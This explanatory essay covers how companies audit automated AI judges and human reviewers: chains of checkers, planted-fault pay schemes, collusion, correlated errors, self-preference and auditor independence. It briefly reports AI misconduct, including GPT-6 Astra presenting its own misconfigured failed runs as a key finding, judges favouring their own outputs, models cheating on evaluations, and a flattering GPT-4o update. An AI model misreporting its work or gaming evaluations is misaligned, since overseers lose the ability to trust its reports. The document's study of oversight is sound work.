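An audit that finds 12 wrong verdicts in a sample of 200 is only as accurate as the auditor's own judgments. Auditors can misread a rule or become more lenient over time, just like the evaluators they check. Someone else could re-judge a sample of the auditor's work, but that person's judgments would need checking too.

The chain of checks on auditors must continue forever, run in a circle where evaluators check one another, or stop at a person or thing that nobody checks. No company can keep adding checks forever, so it has to settle for one of the other two.

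### Where checking can stop

The checking of auditors can safely stop at an answer that anyone can prove right or wrong. If a company's assistant says a $240 order with a 15% restocking fee gets a $204 refund, an auditor can redo the calculation, and so can anyone who doubts the auditor.

*Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) explains why it matters that people can repeat a check, using the example of a doping test with two blood samples. The laboratory that tests the last sample can report whatever it likes, because no blood remains for anyone to check its report. The first laboratory then has no reason to be honest either, because its report will only be compared with that unreliable one. The same reasoning applies to 1,000 samples, working backwards from the last. By contrast, people can check a mathematical proof any number of times. Strulovici proves that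 in such cases a scheme can keep checkers honest by rewarding those whose findings later checks confirm, even if none of them cares about the truth.

Later auditors can recheck a stored answer about a refund, as they can the proof, if the company also kept the refund policy as it stood that day. If someone has overwritten the policy, they have nothing to check the earlier auditors' judgments against. Rereading also doesn't settle matters of taste, such as whether a reply is patronising.

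If auditors check one another, no one has to be at the top. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a circle in which B monitors A, C monitors B's monitoring, and A monitors C's. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that all three have some influence over their own monitors, which makes collusion easy. With automated judges, the greater danger is that they share the same error. Three judges that all rely on an old refund rule will approve one another's mistakes.

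Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a trial in which 936 AI agents carried out research over 12 weeks and criticised one another's work. The researchers concluded that this interaction was not enough to ensure rigour. AI reviewers that read only the text of a study missed flaws that appeared when the code was run on the data, so the most useful check didn't depend on another agent's opinion.

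Debate between judges has produced larger gains, though their cause is unclear. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges argue for up to three rounds about the tricky comparisons in LLMBar. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairs from the same family and pairs of top judges gained at most 5 points. The weak judge may have adopted the stronger one's answers, in which case the company could use the strong judge alone. The software also counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and didn't record how often this happened.

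Later outcomes can be used to check auditors without adding another auditor, because they don't depend on anyone's reading of the criteria. For example, bank records show whether a customer received the promised refund. But these records arrive weeks later and can't show whether the assistant explained the refund clearly.

The remaining option is to treat a few experts' verdicts as final. This is justified for questions of interpretation, because whoever owns an ambiguous refund rule decides what it means. The owner can still be careless or inconsistent, which the company can test by presenting the same case again some weeks later. But on questions of fact, the experts can be wrong. Meta reached this limit when its reviewers' labels came to match its auditors', so the audit could no longer reveal the reviewers' mistakes.

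### What another tier costs

An endless chain of auditors could be surprisingly affordable. If each tier re-judges a share f of the verdicts below it, and each of its judgments costs c times as much, the total cost is:

first tier's cost × (1 + fc + (fc)² + …) = first tier's cost / (1 − fc)

This holds as long as fc is below 1. With f = 5% and c = 10, infinitely many tiers would together cost only twice as much as the first.

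The samples become too small at the higher tiers. Starting from 10,000 verdicts, the auditors would check 500, the next tier 25, and the tier above that one or two. Checking 25 audits has a 95% chance of revealing a mistake only if the auditors are wrong at least 11% of the time. If they are wrong 5% of the time, the same chance requires 59 checks, however many audits there are. Checking the auditors therefore costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, as this example with invented prices shows.

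| | 1,000,000 verdicts a month | 10,000 verdicts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Automated judge, $0.002 per verdict | $2,000 | $20 |
| Human audits, $2 each | $2,000 (1,000 audits) | $400 (200 audits) |
| Expert checks of the audits, $50 each | $2,950 (59 checks) | $2,950 (59 checks) |
| Experts' share of the total | 42% | 88% |

The thousandfold difference in price between the judge and the human auditor is realistic. The research institute RAND found that an automated grader with a single rubric was sometimes at least as accurate as non-expert humans, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The smaller company could check its auditors once a year, at an average cost of about $246 a month, but an auditor's drift could then go unnoticed for a year.

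### Paying a checker with planted faults

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows how to pay a final checker to do the work when nobody else can observe their effort or findings. A 2010 draft uses the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If Ann pays a bonus for each mismatch, Bob can report one without counting, and if she pays it when the till matches, he can always report a match. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

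In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count to know which report will earn his wage. Ann doesn't need another person to check Bob, because she knows what she took.

The same contract can work in a review queue. Suppose reading an item carefully costs a reviewer $0.20 worth of effort, and the company plants a fault in 5% of items. It pays $0.20 / 0.05 = $4 for reporting a planted fault and $0.20 / 0.95 = $0.21 for passing an item without one. A wrong report earns nothing. If there are no other faults, the reviewer's choices look like this:

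| What the reviewer does | Average pay per item | Effort | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything unread | $0.20 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Reports a fault every time | $0.20 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Reads every item | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

The three choices leave the reviewer equally well off, so a small increase in pay makes reading the best one. With both payments 10% higher, reading leaves the reviewer $0.24 and guessing $0.22. Planting fewer faults requires larger rewards. If 1% of items contain a planted fault, the reward for finding it rises to $20, and at 0.1% to $200. Rahman acknowledges that real payments may be capped.

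AI answers also contain defects that nobody planted. If 10% of the items without planted defects have real ones, a reviewer who reports them loses $0.21 each time. Reading then nets the reviewer $0.18 per item, less than passing everything unread. Raising both payments by more than 11% would make reading worthwhile again, but the reviewer would still lose money on every unplanted defect they reported.

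A better solution is to make these payments only for gold items, whose correct labels the company already knows. The company could plant faults in 5% of items and have experts confirm that another 5% are sound, then pay $4 for each correct report on either kind. Reviewers would have the same incentive to read as before, and they would lose no money by reporting a real defect.

Rahman also considers checkers who take shortcuts that nobody can detect. A shortcut that leads to the same reports as proper checking, whatever the other people do, reveals the same faults, so the company only has to discourage shortcuts that would change the reports. In a review queue, discouraging them depends on planting faults that resemble real ones. If the company plants faults only by deleting deadlines, a reviewer can pass every test by searching each answer for a date, and miss all the other defects.

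The contract can also fail if someone tells the checker where the faults are. Rahman adds that the worker under review shouldn't run the scheme, because the worker could save money by acting so that the checker isn't paid for a correct report. For the same reason, the team that builds an automated judge shouldn't plant the faults for its reviewers or decide their pay.

### When checkers make deals

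Strulovici's 2021 paper considers a chain of monitors who can bribe one another. Each monitor investigates the one before and may then be investigated by the next. A monitor who exposes a false accusation earns a reward, and the monitor who made it pays a fine.

Suppose a monitor gets an $80 reward for reporting a guilty monitor, who is then fined $100. Both gain if the guilty monitor pays the other $90 to keep quiet. To prevent this deal, the reward has to be at least as large as the fine. But a large reward also tempts monitors to invent accusations. To deter them, the expected fine for inventing one must be at least as large as the reward. Some invented accusations go unpunished, so the fine itself has to be larger than the reward. The next monitor's reward then has to match this larger fine, and so on along the chain.

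If an investigation costs $10 and discovers wrongdoing half the time, and no reward can exceed $100, Strulovici's formula requires rewards to grow by at least 5.3% per monitor. Rewards that start at $10 would pass the limit after 45 steps. Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians under these conditions, because honest checking must fail somewhere along the chain, and once it does, earlier monitors have no reason to be honest either.

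The result assumes that no monitor has ethical motives, which is too pessimistic for many review teams. It also assumes that investigations sometimes fail. If they always succeeded, the formula would not require rewards to grow, which is another advantage of provable answers. Automated judges don't take bribes, but reviewers at the same contractor could agree to approve one another's work. Assigning reviews at random and hiding names would make this harder. Strulovici suggests that using several monitors at each level might also help.

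Reviewers who compete for a bonus may instead be tempted to mark one another down. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys research on contests where the competitors help choose the winner. In one study, employees gave coworkers lower grades when competing for promotion. In another, entrepreneurs favoured friends and family. One remedy is to stop people's reports from affecting their own chances. For example, a company could split its reviewers into two groups, have each group grade the other, and award a separate bonus within each group.

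The survey also lists audits as a remedy. Some of the schemes it includes audit only selected reports, such as those that disagree. But if two reviewers have made a deal, their reports will agree, so some audits should also be random. Even the possibility of an audit can deter misconduct. Rahman's draft cites accounts of honest New York police officers who joined corrupt groups as informants. There were only a few, but other officers couldn't tell whom to trust, which may have discouraged corruption.

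### Errors in common

Even an honest, careful auditor can miss the same things as the evaluator. For an audit, independence means that the two make uncorrelated errors, so a mistake by the evaluator doesn't make a mistake by the auditor on the same item any more likely. If each misses a share m of defects and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

Here is what a second checker adds when there are 100 defects and each checker misses 30:

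| Correlation between errors | Defects that both miss | Extra defects that the second checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

Shared errors also distort the audit's estimate of the evaluator's accuracy. The judge described earlier has a net detection rate of 0.65. If 10% of answers are defective, an auditor with the same error rates but independent errors would measure that rate as 0.37. An auditor who made exactly the same errors as the judge would catch none of them and would measure the rate as a perfect 1.

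Asking the same model to vote several times adds very little information. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by a Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Accuracy for the smallest Qwen3 model rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

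Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. All the judges had the same prompt, which may have caused them to make the same mistakes. A company that wants an independent auditor should therefore change the evidence and the instructions as well as the model. Netflix's model for comparing reasons comes from the same family as its judge, so it was sensible to test that model against human raters.

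### Judges that favour their own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than the quality deserves. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models score summaries from one to five and say whether they had written each one. A model's own summary may be better than the others, so a higher score for it isn't necessarily bias.

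Human scores can help separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a real difference in quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 7.5 and a rival's 6.5, while experts give them 7.0 and 6.8. The judge's averages differ by 1.0 and the experts' by 0.2, which suggests a self-preference of 0.8. *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides a statistical framework for estimating an automated grader's biases alongside the results that researchers want to measure.

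*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. According to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a short research note, a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader agreed with the experts less often on work from capable OpenAI models. This may be self-preference, but strong work is also harder to grade, and the experts agreed with one another less often on it too.

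Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could make it worse. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), at the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for employees. Tasks like these could help expose self-preference, because Epoch's standards would show whether a model had preferred its own output to an employee's better work. That would be stronger evidence of bias than a preference alone.

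*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier Epoch pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra misjudged its own work. It set the token limit too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra could easily accept the same explanation, but an auditor who checked the settings would find the mistake.

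### Who employs the auditor

An auditor with independent judgment can still lack the power to report what they find. That power depends on who employs the auditor, who can overrule a finding and who sees the results. If the manager responsible for a launch also supervises the auditor, reporting a problem can hurt the auditor's career. It makes sense for auditors to report to someone outside the product team, and for anyone who overrules them to record the reason. Expert testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, but their doubts were of little use without a rule for when to delay a release.

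Technical guidance on automated graders can't settle these questions. RAND found that a single rubric worked better than more complicated grading methods, and that automatic prompt optimisation often overfitted to synthetic validation data. The overfitting is a good reason to validate a grader on real work with human labels. *Skewed Score* can help a company measure a grader's bias, but the company still has to decide how much bias is acceptable and whether a poor result can stop a release.

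Outside reviewers may depend on the company for access, though not for promotion. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR, an independent group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. Anthropic had said in August 2026 that its AI had not yet sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had probably already crossed its threshold, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

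METR's review reached a conclusion less comfortable for Anthropic than Anthropic's own, which is a good sign of independence. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. A second outside group with access to the full report could check that judgment without making trade secrets public.

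Funding can be a problem even when the reviewer controls publication. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the security startup Gray Swan pays for its own public tests of AI models and keeps editorial control. Gray Swan has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Nvidia's models were among the worst in Gray Swan's tests of cheating, so that result shows no sign of favouritism, but readers still need to know about the partnership.

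OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*). How much the public learns from them will depend on whether they can publish findings without OpenAI's approval.
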